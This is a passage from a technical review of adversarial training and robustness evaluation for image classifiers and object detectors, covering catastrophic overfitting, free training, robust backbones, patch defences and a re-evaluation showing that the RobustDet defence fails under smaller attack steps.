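3. Compute the total loss on both new images and keep the one with the higher value.
4. Update the weights on that image, in place of the clean one.

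Each update takes about three forward and three backward passes, compared with eight of each for training on seven-step PGD.

The separate steps don't necessarily make the training images harder overall. In the example, the combined step adds 4 to the total loss, while the box step adds only 2 and the class step lowers the total by 2. As long as the losses are linear, a step along the total gradient raises the total loss the most. Any advantage of Zhang and Wang's method must come from curvature, or from showing the model larger errors in one task at a time.

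### SSD with and without adversarial training

Zhang and Wang trained SSD in five ways on PASCAL VOC and attacked each version with ε = 8. The last two columns show mAP under DAG and RAP at the same budget.

| Loss attacked in training | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
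| Box | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Total | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Class or box (multi-task) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Training against either loss gave some protection against attacks on both. The multi-task model did best under three of the four attacks, but its clean mAP was a third lower than the ordinary model's. The model trained on the total loss did worst on clean images and under the class-loss attack. Zhang and Wang attributed this to the conflict between the gradients.

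A later comparison casts doubt on that explanation. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained SSDs with their own versions of both methods and attacked the class loss with 20 smaller steps. The multi-task SSD scored 19.6 and the total-loss SSD 20.7. Faster R-CNN also scored slightly higher with the total loss. The gradients do conflict, but separating them may not make a detector more robust.

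Zhang and Wang also varied the number of attack steps. The ordinary SSD's score fell below those of the adversarially trained models within a few steps and then approached zero, while the scores of the models trained on the class loss or the box loss stayed fairly level. A level score can mean that the model is robust or that the attack has stopped making progress. Zhang and Wang do not state their step size, but Li, Chen and Hu report that earlier detector studies set it equal to ε, which is large enough for the attack to jump back and forth across the ε-ball. When Li, Chen and Hu used smaller steps, the retrained multi-task SSD still scored far above the ordinary one, which scored 1.3, so at least part of the robustness is real.

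RAP was a much weaker test of the trained models. It lowered the multi-task model's mAP by only three points and raised the total-loss model's from 38.7 to 40.8. Zhang and Wang nevertheless relied on RAP, with 20 steps, for their COCO results. The multi-task SSD with a VGG-16 backbone fell from 27.8 to 16.5, but five other combinations of detector and backbone lost only 1.6 to 3.1 points. RAP's weakness may explain those small losses as much as the detectors' robustness does.

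The multi-task SSD had an mAP of 49.1 to 49.5 on perturbed images generated using five other detectors, slightly above its clean score of 48.0. This may be because it was trained only on perturbed images. The attacks transferred badly, so these scores don't measure the model's worst-case robustness. They are evidence against severe gradient masking, however, because DAG lowered the mAP to 28.5 when it used the model's own gradients. White-box access therefore helped the attacker, unlike with the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks.

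### Catastrophic overfitting

Zhang and Wang started the attack in each training step from a random point, and experiments on classifiers soon showed how much the starting point can matter. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on one-step attacks with ε = 8 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
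|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Each of these runs took about 12 minutes. Training on seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%, and the best one-step method came within five points of that.

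The two runs that ended at zero had some robustness earlier in training. Wong and colleagues found that such models first become fairly robust and then suddenly lose their robustness to PGD, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the collapse left the model that started from clean images with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% accuracy on clean images.

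Wong and colleagues concluded that developers can train on weak attacks, although evaluators still need strong ones. Some of their evidence doesn't depend on any attack. They trained small networks on MNIST and used a verification program to compute their exact robustness at ε = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The verified accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

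Tramèr and colleagues had found little robustness on MNIST after one-step training with a random start. Their start moved every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so the gradient step then left each value either at its original value or at the edge of its interval. Wong and colleagues drew each pixel's starting value from the whole interval, and believed that training needs this variety.

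Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the belief that training needs varied perturbations by training on PGD perturbations pushed to the corners of the ball. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not necessary. They argued that the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance.

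The formula from Andriushchenko and Flammarion for the size of the perturbation fits the results of Wong and colleagues. With ε = 8, a random start followed by a step of 8 leaves about half of the pixel values at the edge of their interval and spreads the rest between the clean value and the edge, which gives a root-mean-square change of about 6.5. A step of 10 raises it to 7.1. A step of 16 puts every value at the edge, so the change is the full 8 and the random start no longer helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then removed the random start and used a step of 7 from the clean image. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for a random start and a step of 10.

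They also followed one run of plain FGSM training through its collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the one-step attack had been almost as strong as the multi-step attack.

The change came from the loss becoming much less linear around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Even a network with one layer of four filters showed the same collapse. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

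On CIFAR-10, a random start only raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6 to 9. At 10, accuracy under PGD was again zero. Training on two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 2 or ε = 4, even without the penalty.

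### Later explanations and remedies

Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed that the cause is "self-fitting", in which the network learns to recognise information carried by the one-step perturbation. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker plants in training data to control a model's predictions.

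Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse in robustness took only about 75 batches. Pan then moved in steps from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this path, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so minimizing the loss did little to move the weights back.

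Pan's experiment also shows that a few steps may not be enough to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with three steps of PGD at a step size of 2 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD showed that the model had lost most of its robustness.

*SORA* (2026), which also proposes a one-step method, groups the existing remedies by whether they add randomness, adapt the step size or add a penalty to the loss. N-FGSM is in the first group. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), it draws its starting noise from an interval twice as wide as the budget and doesn't project the result back into the ball. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a penalty. It reports that, before the collapse, a few one-step examples already lower the loss they were meant to raise, and that penalising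 these examples prevents the collapse.

Without a remedy for catastrophic overfitting, the success of one-step training can depend on chance. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a control that trained with plain FGSM steps on three random seeds. One run collapsed, and the other two averaged 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method reached 49.62% with 1.42 times the computation of FGSM training.

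Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD after each epoch and reset the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this check and in none with it, and it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training still uses one-step attacks, but a many-step test is needed to detect when they have stopped working. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because there the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

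### Has it happened in detectors?

All of these experiments used classifiers. No published report seems to describe catastrophic overfitting in a detector, though perhaps only because nobody has looked closely. The SSD that Li, Chen and Hu trained with the multi-task method kept 19.6 mAP under 20 small steps, whereas a collapsed model should have scored close to zero. Zhang and Wang's original recipe also used a random start and a budget no larger than 9, both of which protected classifiers.

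Pre-training may offer further protection. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that one-step training at ε = 8 stayed stable when it fine-tuned pre-trained classifiers. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Caltech256, one of the same datasets, ended with almost no accuracy under PGD. Two methods that adjust only a small part of a pre-trained transformer's weights worked up to ε = 12, but one collapsed at 16. Detectors usually start from a pre-trained backbone, so they may benefit in the same way. But Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, so pre-training can't explain why theirs kept some robustness.

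### "Free" training and ten-step PGD

Li, Chen and Hu compared low-compute and high-compute adversarial training directly on Faster R-CNN. Their low-compute method was "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2019. Ordinary training already runs a backward pass to compute the gradient for the weights, and the same pass can compute the gradient for the image with little extra work. Free training uses both gradients at once to update the weights and move the perturbation by ε · sign(∇L), then clips the perturbation to the ball.

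It then repeats the same batch with the new weights and perturbation. After m of these replays, it moves on to the next batch, starting from the last perturbation. It makes only 1/m as many passes through the data as ordinary training, to keep the total computation about the same.

With four replays, the detector first sees each image with a perturbation left over from other images, and then with one, two and three gradient steps computed for the image itself. Free training therefore lies between FGSM and PGD, because it computes one gradient per weight update but accumulates the steps while the weights change. It can still suffer catastrophic overfitting, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw in free training of classifiers at large perturbation budgets.

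Li, Chen and Hu trained detectors on PASCAL VOC with ε = 8 and tested them with 20 steps of size 2. The table gives AP50. The last column is for an attack on the class and box losses together, weighted by how common each class is.

| Training | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 2 replays | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Free, 4 replays | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
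| Free, 6 replays | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 34.6 |

Free training with four replays came within a point of ten-step PGD training in every column. With two replays, the detector was less robust but more accurate on clean images, and with six it was worse than with four in every column. On all four detectors, attacking both losses did less damage than attacking the class loss alone, as would happen if the two losses' gradients conflicted.

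Li, Chen and Hu list the training time as 20× for PGD and 2× for free training. Their 2× schedule is 24 epochs long, so both figures appear to be multiples of a standard 12-epoch schedule. If so, PGD training took about ten times as long as free training, as expected, since it computes ten extra gradients per update.

### Adversarially pre-trained backbones

All four detectors in that comparison started from a ResNet-50 backbone that had already been adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. Earlier work on robust detectors started from ordinary backbones and used adversarial training only on the detection data. Li, Chen and Hu varied the backbone's starting weights, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and the backbone's learning rate (how fast its weights change). All the detectors below used free training with four replays.

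| Backbone's earlier training | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | Class-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ImageNet | SGD | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary, as part of a VOC detector | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarial, ImageNet | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial, ImageNet | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial, ImageNet | AdamW | Zero | 64.5 | 30.0 |
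| Adversarial, ImageNet | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Replacing the ordinary ImageNet backbone with the adversarially trained one, with the optimiser and learning rate unchanged, raised AP50 by 13.3 points under attack and by 20.1 on clean images. Replacing free training with ten-step PGD had raised AP50 under the same attack by 0.2 points. With the backbone frozen, so that only the rest of the detector learned, AP50 under attack was 30.0. Most of the detector's robustness therefore came from training on a different task. Much of the benefit disappeared with AdamW at the full learning rate, probably because fine-tuning overwrote what the backbone had learned. Training a detector with an ordinary backbone for ten times as long did not close the gap.

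These results weaken the case that attacks needing little compute are enough for training. Li, Chen and Hu note that most adversarial pre-training on ImageNet uses two or three steps of PGD and takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training. Their detectors take little compute to train because they start from published backbones that others have already trained this way. Their experiment shows that one gradient per update is enough to adapt a robust backbone to detection. They suggest that free training could also work for pre-training the backbone, but they did not test this.

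The pattern held on COCO with ε = 4. Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS and the transformer detector DN-DETR, each once with an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone and once with an adversarially trained one. Under the class-loss attack, the adversarially trained backbone raised AP50 from 18.6 to 25.5 for Faster R-CNN, from 17.7 to 25.2 for FCOS and from 18.4 to 27.7 for DN-DETR. A newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, which was also more robust as a classifier, raised all three to about 32, so the choice of backbone affected AP50 under this attack more than the choice of detector did.

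Li, Chen and Hu suggest that small disturbances grow as they pass through a network, so it helps to suppress them early. To test this, they split an ImageNet classifier in half and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 38.56% when they trained the early layers and 9.88% when they trained the late ones.

### Training against patches and printed clothing

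Training on faint noise over the whole image may not help against a printed patch, which is not limited to a small ε. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted free training to this threat. Their method starts from an adversarially trained backbone, uses eight replays, and combines faint noise over the whole image (ε = 4) with stronger patches on individual objects.

Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random place inside its box. A fixed position would let the detector use the patch to locate the box, much as a classifier can use a leaked label. The method divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest average gradients. Pixel values in those squares can change by up to 64, in steps of 8. The method uses the same gradient to select the squares and update the perturbation, so it needs no separate search for a good location.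 Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the earlier method of Li, Chen and Hu.

Li, Zhu and colleagues used images of people to test the detector against three attacks designed to work in the physical world. AdvPatch is a printed patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothing with a pattern. The scores are AP50 for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
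|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image noise only (Li, Chen and Hu) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Ten defences of other kinds, most of which try to remove or suppress patches, scored at most 6.0 against either clothing attack when the attacker took the defence into account. Training on whole-image noise did much better against clothing, although it was not designed for physical attacks. A version of PBCAT trained only on patches, without the whole-image noise, scored 35.4, 1.6 and 0.8 on the three attacks, about the same as ordinary training.

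The low-compute training also improved robustness to a long attack. On COCO, Li, Zhu and colleagues placed a patch on every object and optimised it with 200 PGD steps of size 2, enough to cross the full range of pixel values. Under this attack, AP50 was 18.4 after ordinary training, 30.7 after training on whole-image noise and 37.8 after PBCAT. However, the gains varied between detectors. DN-DETR trained with PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

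When Li, Zhu and colleagues made the training patches much larger, learning was slow and robustness fell. They call this "training collapse" and suggest that large patches hide too much of the object. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness is lost suddenly.

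## A robust detector undone by a smaller step size

Adversarial training usually makes a detector much less accurate on clean images. Zhang and Wang's multi-task SSD, for example, lost a third of its clean mAP. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) tried to avoid that loss in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. Their detector, RobustDet, appeared almost as accurate as an ordinary SSD on clean images and more robust than earlier adversarially trained detectors. The robustness disappeared when other researchers attacked the same model with smaller steps.

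### Filters that change with the image

Dong and colleagues suspected that one set of weights cannot work equally well on clean and adversarial images. To test this, they took a detector trained with the multi-task method, trained it for five more steps on a batch of clean or adversarial images, and measured its loss on a batch of the other kind. Over 3,000 trials the loss rose for most images, whereas training on clean images usually lowered the loss on other clean images.

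RobustDet therefore changes its convolution filters, the small grids of weights that extract features from an image, to suit each input. A separate network, the adversarial image discriminator, first processes the image and outputs M weights, π₁ to π_M, which add up to 1. Each convolutional layer stores M versions of its filters and uses their weighted sum:

θ = π₁θ₁ + π₂θ₂ + … + π_Mθ_M

The discriminator learns from groups of three images, two of the same kind (both clean or both adversarial) and one of the other kind. Its loss for each group is

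max(0, JS(same kind) − JS(different kinds) + 0.6)

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of weights differ. The loss reaches zero only if the divergence between a clean and an adversarial image is at least 0.6 larger than the divergence between two images of the same kind. This is strict, because JS cannot exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms. If each layer had two versions of its filters, the discriminator would have to give them weights of about 0.98 and 0.02 for clean images and the reverse for adversarial ones, which is almost the same as switching between two detectors.

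Dong and colleagues added this loss to make it harder for an attacker to fool the discriminator. Without it, RobustDet's AP50 under an attack on the class loss was 37.3 instead of 41.5. They also built a second version, RobustDet*, which learns to reconstruct the clean image from the detector's features. This is meant to make an adversarial image produce nearly the same features as its clean original.

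### The original tests

Dong and colleagues attacked the class loss and the box loss separately, using 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8, and also ran DAG for 150 steps. They said that they followed the settings of earlier detector studies, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives a step size. These are the AP50 scores they listed for PASCAL VOC:

| Detector | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG |
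|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Multi-task SSD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| RobustDet* | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 56.6 |

RobustDet lost only two points on clean images and beat the multi-task SSD by at least 12 points under every attack. In the supplement, Dong and colleagues report that the method also worked on other detector designs. Under the class-loss attack, it raised the score of Faster R-CNN from 1.9 to 26.5 and that of YOLOX, a one-stage detector, from 2.8 to 32.3.

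Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps, testing RobustDet against FGSM and against PGD with 5, 10 and 20 steps. The ordinary SSD's score fell sharply as the number of steps grew, while RobustDet's held up well. They concluded that RobustDet could withstand attacks somewhat different from those it was trained on.

### The same weights under smaller steps

In the study that also compared pre-trained backbones, Li, Chen and Hu retested RobustDet, which they call AARD, using the released code and trained weights. They kept ε = 8 and the 20 steps, and changed only the step size, reducing it from ε to ε/4, or from 8 to 2.

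AP50 under the class-loss attack fell to 0.7, compared with the published 41.5. An SSD with no defence scored 1.3 under the same attack. The test used the weights that Dong and colleagues released, so differences in training can't explain the drop.

Li, Chen and Hu concluded that the discriminator had learned to recognise only large perturbations. This would also explain why RobustDet did no better than an undefended detector, despite being trained on adversarial images. When the discriminator misclassifies an attacked image as clean, it selects the filters learned for clean images, and nothing in training forced those filters to be robust.

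The discriminator's loss may have encouraged this mistake. It trains the discriminator to distinguish clean images from attacked ones but sets no target for anything in between. If the attack used in training also had a step size of 8, the training images would have included few faint perturbations, or none.

### Three levels or nine

Suppose an attack starts from the clean image with α = ε = 8. The first step changes every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by +8 or −8, producing exactly the FGSM image. If the gradient at a pixel then changes sign, the next step returns that pixel to its original value, and another step in the same direction takes its change to the opposite limit. After any number of steps, each change can only be −8, 0 or +8, except in pixels dark or bright enough for the 0 to 255 limit to affect them.

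With α = 2 there are nine possible levels: −8, −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table shows how one pixel value changes under both step sizes, using the same gradient signs for each, although in a real attack the signs would soon differ.

| Step | Sign of gradient | Change with α = 8 | Change with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | +8 | +2 |
| 2 | + | +8 | +4 |
| 3 | − | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | − | −8 | 0 |
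| 5 | + | 0 | +2 |
| 6 | − | −8 | 0 |

An SSD input of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, so even the coarse grid, with three levels for each value, has an enormous number of points, including every corner of the ε-ball. Some of those points would probably have fooled RobustDet, but the attack had little chance of finding them because a gradient describes the loss close to the current image, and a step of 8 moves far from it. The search on the two-input loss in the first section failed in the same way when α equalled ε.

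Large steps also prevent the attack from trying small perturbations. When α = 8, a pixel value whose change has returned to 0 moves by 8 again at the next step if its gradient is nonzero. Each pixel value is therefore changed by 8 in at least one of any two successive images, so at least one of the two has an average change of 4 or more. With α = 2, the average change is 2 after the first step and at most 4 after the second.

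If the discriminator classifies the faint early changes of the small-step attack as clean, the attack begins against the fragile filters. Because the discriminator is part of the network, the gradient also includes each pixel's effect on the filter weights, so the attack can keep the wrong filters in use as it enlarges the perturbation. The large-step attack starts with a full-size perturbation, which the discriminator detects, so the attack computes its next gradient through the robust filters. This account fits the scores, but confirming it would require recording the discriminator's output at each step.

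It also explains why the original test with different numbers of steps revealed nothing. With a fixed starting point and α = ε, attacks of 5, 10 and 20 steps follow the same path and differ only in where they stop, so adding steps can't help much if the path is poor.

RobustDet's result against DAG fits less well. The detector kept an AP50 of 52.0 after 150 steps, even though DAG in its original form changes no pixel value by more than 0.5 per step. Dong and colleagues don't give DAG's step size either, so they may have used larger steps. DAG also uses a different loss. Small steps may therefore be necessary to break RobustDet but not sufficient.

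Always using small steps wouldn't solve the problem, because the logit-squeezing classifiers withstood small steps better than large ones. Auto-PGD shrinks its step size during the attack, so it can cover both cases in one run.

### Class-aware training

Li, Chen and Hu also tested the multi-task method and a later form of adversarial training. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, had noticed that an attack on a detector's total loss often leaves some objects in an image correctly detected. One box with a very high loss, or a class with many objects, can dominate the gradient. They therefore attacked a balanced loss:

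L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σⱼ [min(class lossⱼ, 6) + min(box lossⱼ, 6)]

C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of candidate boxes matched to objects of class c, and j runs over those boxes. Suppose nine boxes match chairs and one matches a dog. An ordinary average would give the dog's box a tenth of the weight, but this loss gives it half. A loss above the limit of 6 has no gradient, so the attack doesn't keep trying to raise the loss on a box where it is already that high.

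Ten-step PGD on the balanced loss reduced an undefended SSD's AP50 to 0.6, compared with 1.2 for an attack on the class loss and 4.3 for one on the box loss. Chen, Kung and Chen then trained an SSD with adversarial images made using the balanced loss. It scored 51.3 on clean VOC images. Under attacks on its class loss, it scored 32.5 with FGSM and 22.4 with ten-step PGD, so the one-step test overstated its robustness by ten points.

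Balancing the classes made little difference on VOC, where most images contain few classes. A variant that limited each object's loss but didn't balance the classes scored 22.9 under the ten-step attack. On COCO, whose images contain more classes, the class-aware detector scored 14.2 and the unbalanced variant 10.0.

When Li, Chen and Hu attacked the class loss with 20 steps of size 2, both the class-aware and the multi-task detectors kept an AP50 of about 20. Unlike RobustDet, they stayed partly robust at the smaller step size. But neither clearly beat an SSD with plain adversarial training on the total loss, so their more elaborate training brought little or no benefit under this attack.

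### Comparing retrained detectors

It's unclear from the new scores for these two methods how much the smaller step size mattered. Dong and colleagues say on their code page that neither group had released its code, and they provide their own reproductions of both methods. Li, Chen and Hu also had to retrain the detectors, so a gap between an old score and a new one may come from the attack, the training or both.

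The multi-task method had already scored lower in an earlier reproduction. Zhang and Wang reported 29.1 under a class-loss attack. Chen, Kung and Chen could not find the number of attack steps in Zhang and Wang's paper, so they chose the settings that came closest to its results. Their faster version of the method scored 22.1 under ten-step PGD, only a few points above what Li, Chen and Hu later measured. Much of the drop from 29.1 may therefore not be due to the step size.

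Details of the network can matter as much as the training method. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, trained the multi-task SSD with and without batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales signals inside the network. The detector scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under a class-loss attack with batch normalisation, and 64.1 and 16.8 without it. *LipSSD* limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, but the difference between the two versions is large.

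The original comparison between RobustDet and the multi-task SSD also involved a difference in batch normalisation. Zhang and Wang kept the batch normalisation layers and Dong and colleagues removed them, so part of RobustDet's advantage on clean images may have come from removing those layers and not from the switching filters.

### Limits of the re-evaluation

Li, Chen and Hu attacked three losses: the class loss, the box loss, and a class-weighted combination of the two. They did not run AutoAttack because it required too much computation. A stronger attack could lower RobustDet's AP50 of 0.7 by less than a point, so the omission matters more for the other two detectors, whose scores of about 20 are only upper bounds on their robustness.

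The tested model's clean AP50 of 75.4 matches plain RobustDet, not RobustDet*. The published scores for RobustDet*, COCO, Faster R-CNN and YOLOX come from separately trained models, so the 0.7 result doesn't directly refute them. But all of these models rely on the same kind of discriminator and probably share its weakness.

There is some evidence that the design can provide a little robustness when other people train it. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) rebuilt RobustDet's switching filters in a Faster R-CNN for road scenes and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget. The rebuilt detector's mAP under attack was 6.2, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary version. On clean images it scored 19.8, compared with 30.2, a loss of about a third, much like the multi-task SSD's. The paper doesn't give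 the attack's step size, so the 6.2 may also be too high.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit proposed another way to recognise attacked images, which compares the output of an object detector with that of a segmentation model, which outlines each object. The method flags an image if the two outputs disagree too much. It too works less well on faint perturbations, though these also do less damage. They tested it with an adaptive attack designed to make the two models' outputs agree. The attack reduced the detector's mAP to 1.2 and the segmentation model's to 2.7, but the method still recognised most of the attacked images. Given a random attacked image and a random clean one, it would rate the attacked one as more suspicious about 95% of the time.

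### The original figures in later papers

Dong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the re-evaluation, which first appeared in 2023 and came out in a journal in 2025. In November 2025 their code page still had scripts to reproduce their paper's results, with no mention of the re-evaluation.

Papers from 2026 still treat RobustDet as a working defence. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit present it as an alternative to adversarial training. They conclude from their rebuilt version that it makes a detector more robust, though they rate their own method higher. Lébé and colleagues list it among existing defences and cite the paper by Li, Chen and Hu, but they don't mention in the main text that RobustDet failed under smaller steps.

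Winter and colleagues wrote in 2026 that object detection still had no standardised evaluation. A reader who sees the 41.5 in the original paper therefore can't look up the 0.7 on a leaderboard like RobustBench.

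## Sixty-one detectors under one step and under twenty

A one-step test usually overstates robustness, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of several detectors is the most robust. If FGSM added ten points to every detector's score, the ranking would still be right, and the evaluator would save most of the computation. The best evidence on whether one-step attacks rank detectors correctly comes from DetecBench, the object-detection half of a 2025 benchmark. Its developers ran one-step and many-step attacks on a large collection of undefended detectors.

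### How DetecBench attacks its detectors

DetecBench covers 61 detectors based on about 35 designs, ranging from Faster R-CNN to transformer detectors published in 2024. Nearly all of them were trained on COCO, and most are public models that the benchmark's developers downloaded. The attack results are for COCO's 5,000 validation images.

The developers attacked the detectors with FGSM, BIM and PGD at ε = 8/255. All three attacks raise the loss between the detector's predictions and the true objects. The two iterative attacks used a step size α of 0.01 (2.55/255) and ran for up to 20 steps, and the developers recorded mAP at several points during the run. A 20-step attack on 5,000 images needs 100,000 gradient computations per detector. For all 61 detectors, that is about six million, compared with 305,000 for FGSM.

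### The one-step ranking and the clean ranking

Under the one-step FGSM attack, most detectors' scores correlated strongly with their clean mAP. The developers describe the correlation under a 20-step attack as weak in one passage and absent in another.

If detectors keep similar shares of their clean mAP under FGSM, the one-step test mostly repeats the clean ranking. Suppose three detectors have clean mAPs of 50, 45 and 40, and each keeps 60% of its score under FGSM. Their scores fall to 30, 27 and 24, which is the same order as before. If a 20-step attack leaves them with 3, 9 and 6, the detector that FGSM ranked as the most robust has the lowest score.

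Nguyen and colleagues describe a measure that separates the two kinds of information. They borrow it from research on natural changes in images, where it goes by the name effective robustness:

effective robustness = mAP under attack − β(clean mAP)

β is a curve, fitted across many models, that predicts a detector's score under attack from its clean score. In the example, β is 0.6 times the clean mAP, so all three detectors have an effective robustness of zero under FGSM. The closer the real FGSM scores lie to such a curve, the less the one-step test adds to a clean evaluation.

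The two correlations also limit how well FGSM can predict the 20-step scores. If FGSM scores have correlation a with clean mAP, and 20-step scores have correlation b with it, then the correlation between FGSM and 20-step scores on the same detectors must lie in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, for example, the range is −0.34 to 0.52. With b = 0.3, the upper end rises to 0.69. These values are illustrative because the developers describe the correlations in words. But a strong correlation in one test and almost none in the other would rule out close agreement between the two rankings.

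The results for particular designs also show that clean mAP is a poor guide to the 20-step score. Transformer detectors had the highest clean scores, but apart from a few with large Swin backbones (a type of transformer), they were no more robust than other designs. TOOD, a one-stage detector, scored relatively high under the iterative attacks when it used a Swin backbone, but was among the lowest when it used ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone. The number of parameters was unrelated to the FGSM score, but larger models did moderately better under the iterative attacks.

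### Other explanations for the contrast

FGSM may have kept the clean order because it was weak. DetecBench's formula for FGSM moves each pixel value by α and then clips the change to ε. The paper gives ε = 8/255 for the FGSM test but no α. If FGSM used the same α as the other attacks, it changed each value by 2.55 on the 0–255 scale, less than a third of the budget, and produced the same images as BIM's first step. An attack that changes nothing correlates perfectly with clean mAP, so a weak enough attack always preserves the clean ranking. The contrast would then partly reflect perturbation size rather than the number of steps.

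Two tests could separate these effects. One would run FGSM with α = 8/255 on every detector, and the other would run 20 small steps within a budget of 2.55. If the 20-step scores at the smaller budget also followed clean mAP, perturbation size would explain the contrast.

The same problem affects the start of the BIM curves. No pixel value can change by more than 7.65 in the first three steps, so BIM can't reach the full budget until its fourth step. Some of the early fall in mAP therefore comes from the perturbation getting larger, and would happen even if the later gradients were no better than the first.

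A floor effect could also weaken the correlation. If 20 steps reduce most detectors to nearly zero, the small differences that remain may depend on which few objects the attack missed. Something similar happened in SemSegBench, the half of the benchmark that covers segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Its developers found that attacks with ε = 8/255 made almost all of these models fail completely, and concluded that such attacks were too strong for studying correlations. When they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the models kept more of their performance, and their scores under attack correlated strongly with their clean scores.

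However, low scores alone don't remove a correlation, since dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged. DetecBench also tested the detectors on fog, blur, noise and other corruptions. Their combined scores were very low because some corruptions made them fail almost completely, yet those scores still correlated strongly with clean mAP. The differences between the TOOD models also suggest that some variation remained under the iterative attacks. A floor effect may account for part of the lost correlation, and repeating the iterative attacks at ε = 2/255 or 4/255 would show how much.

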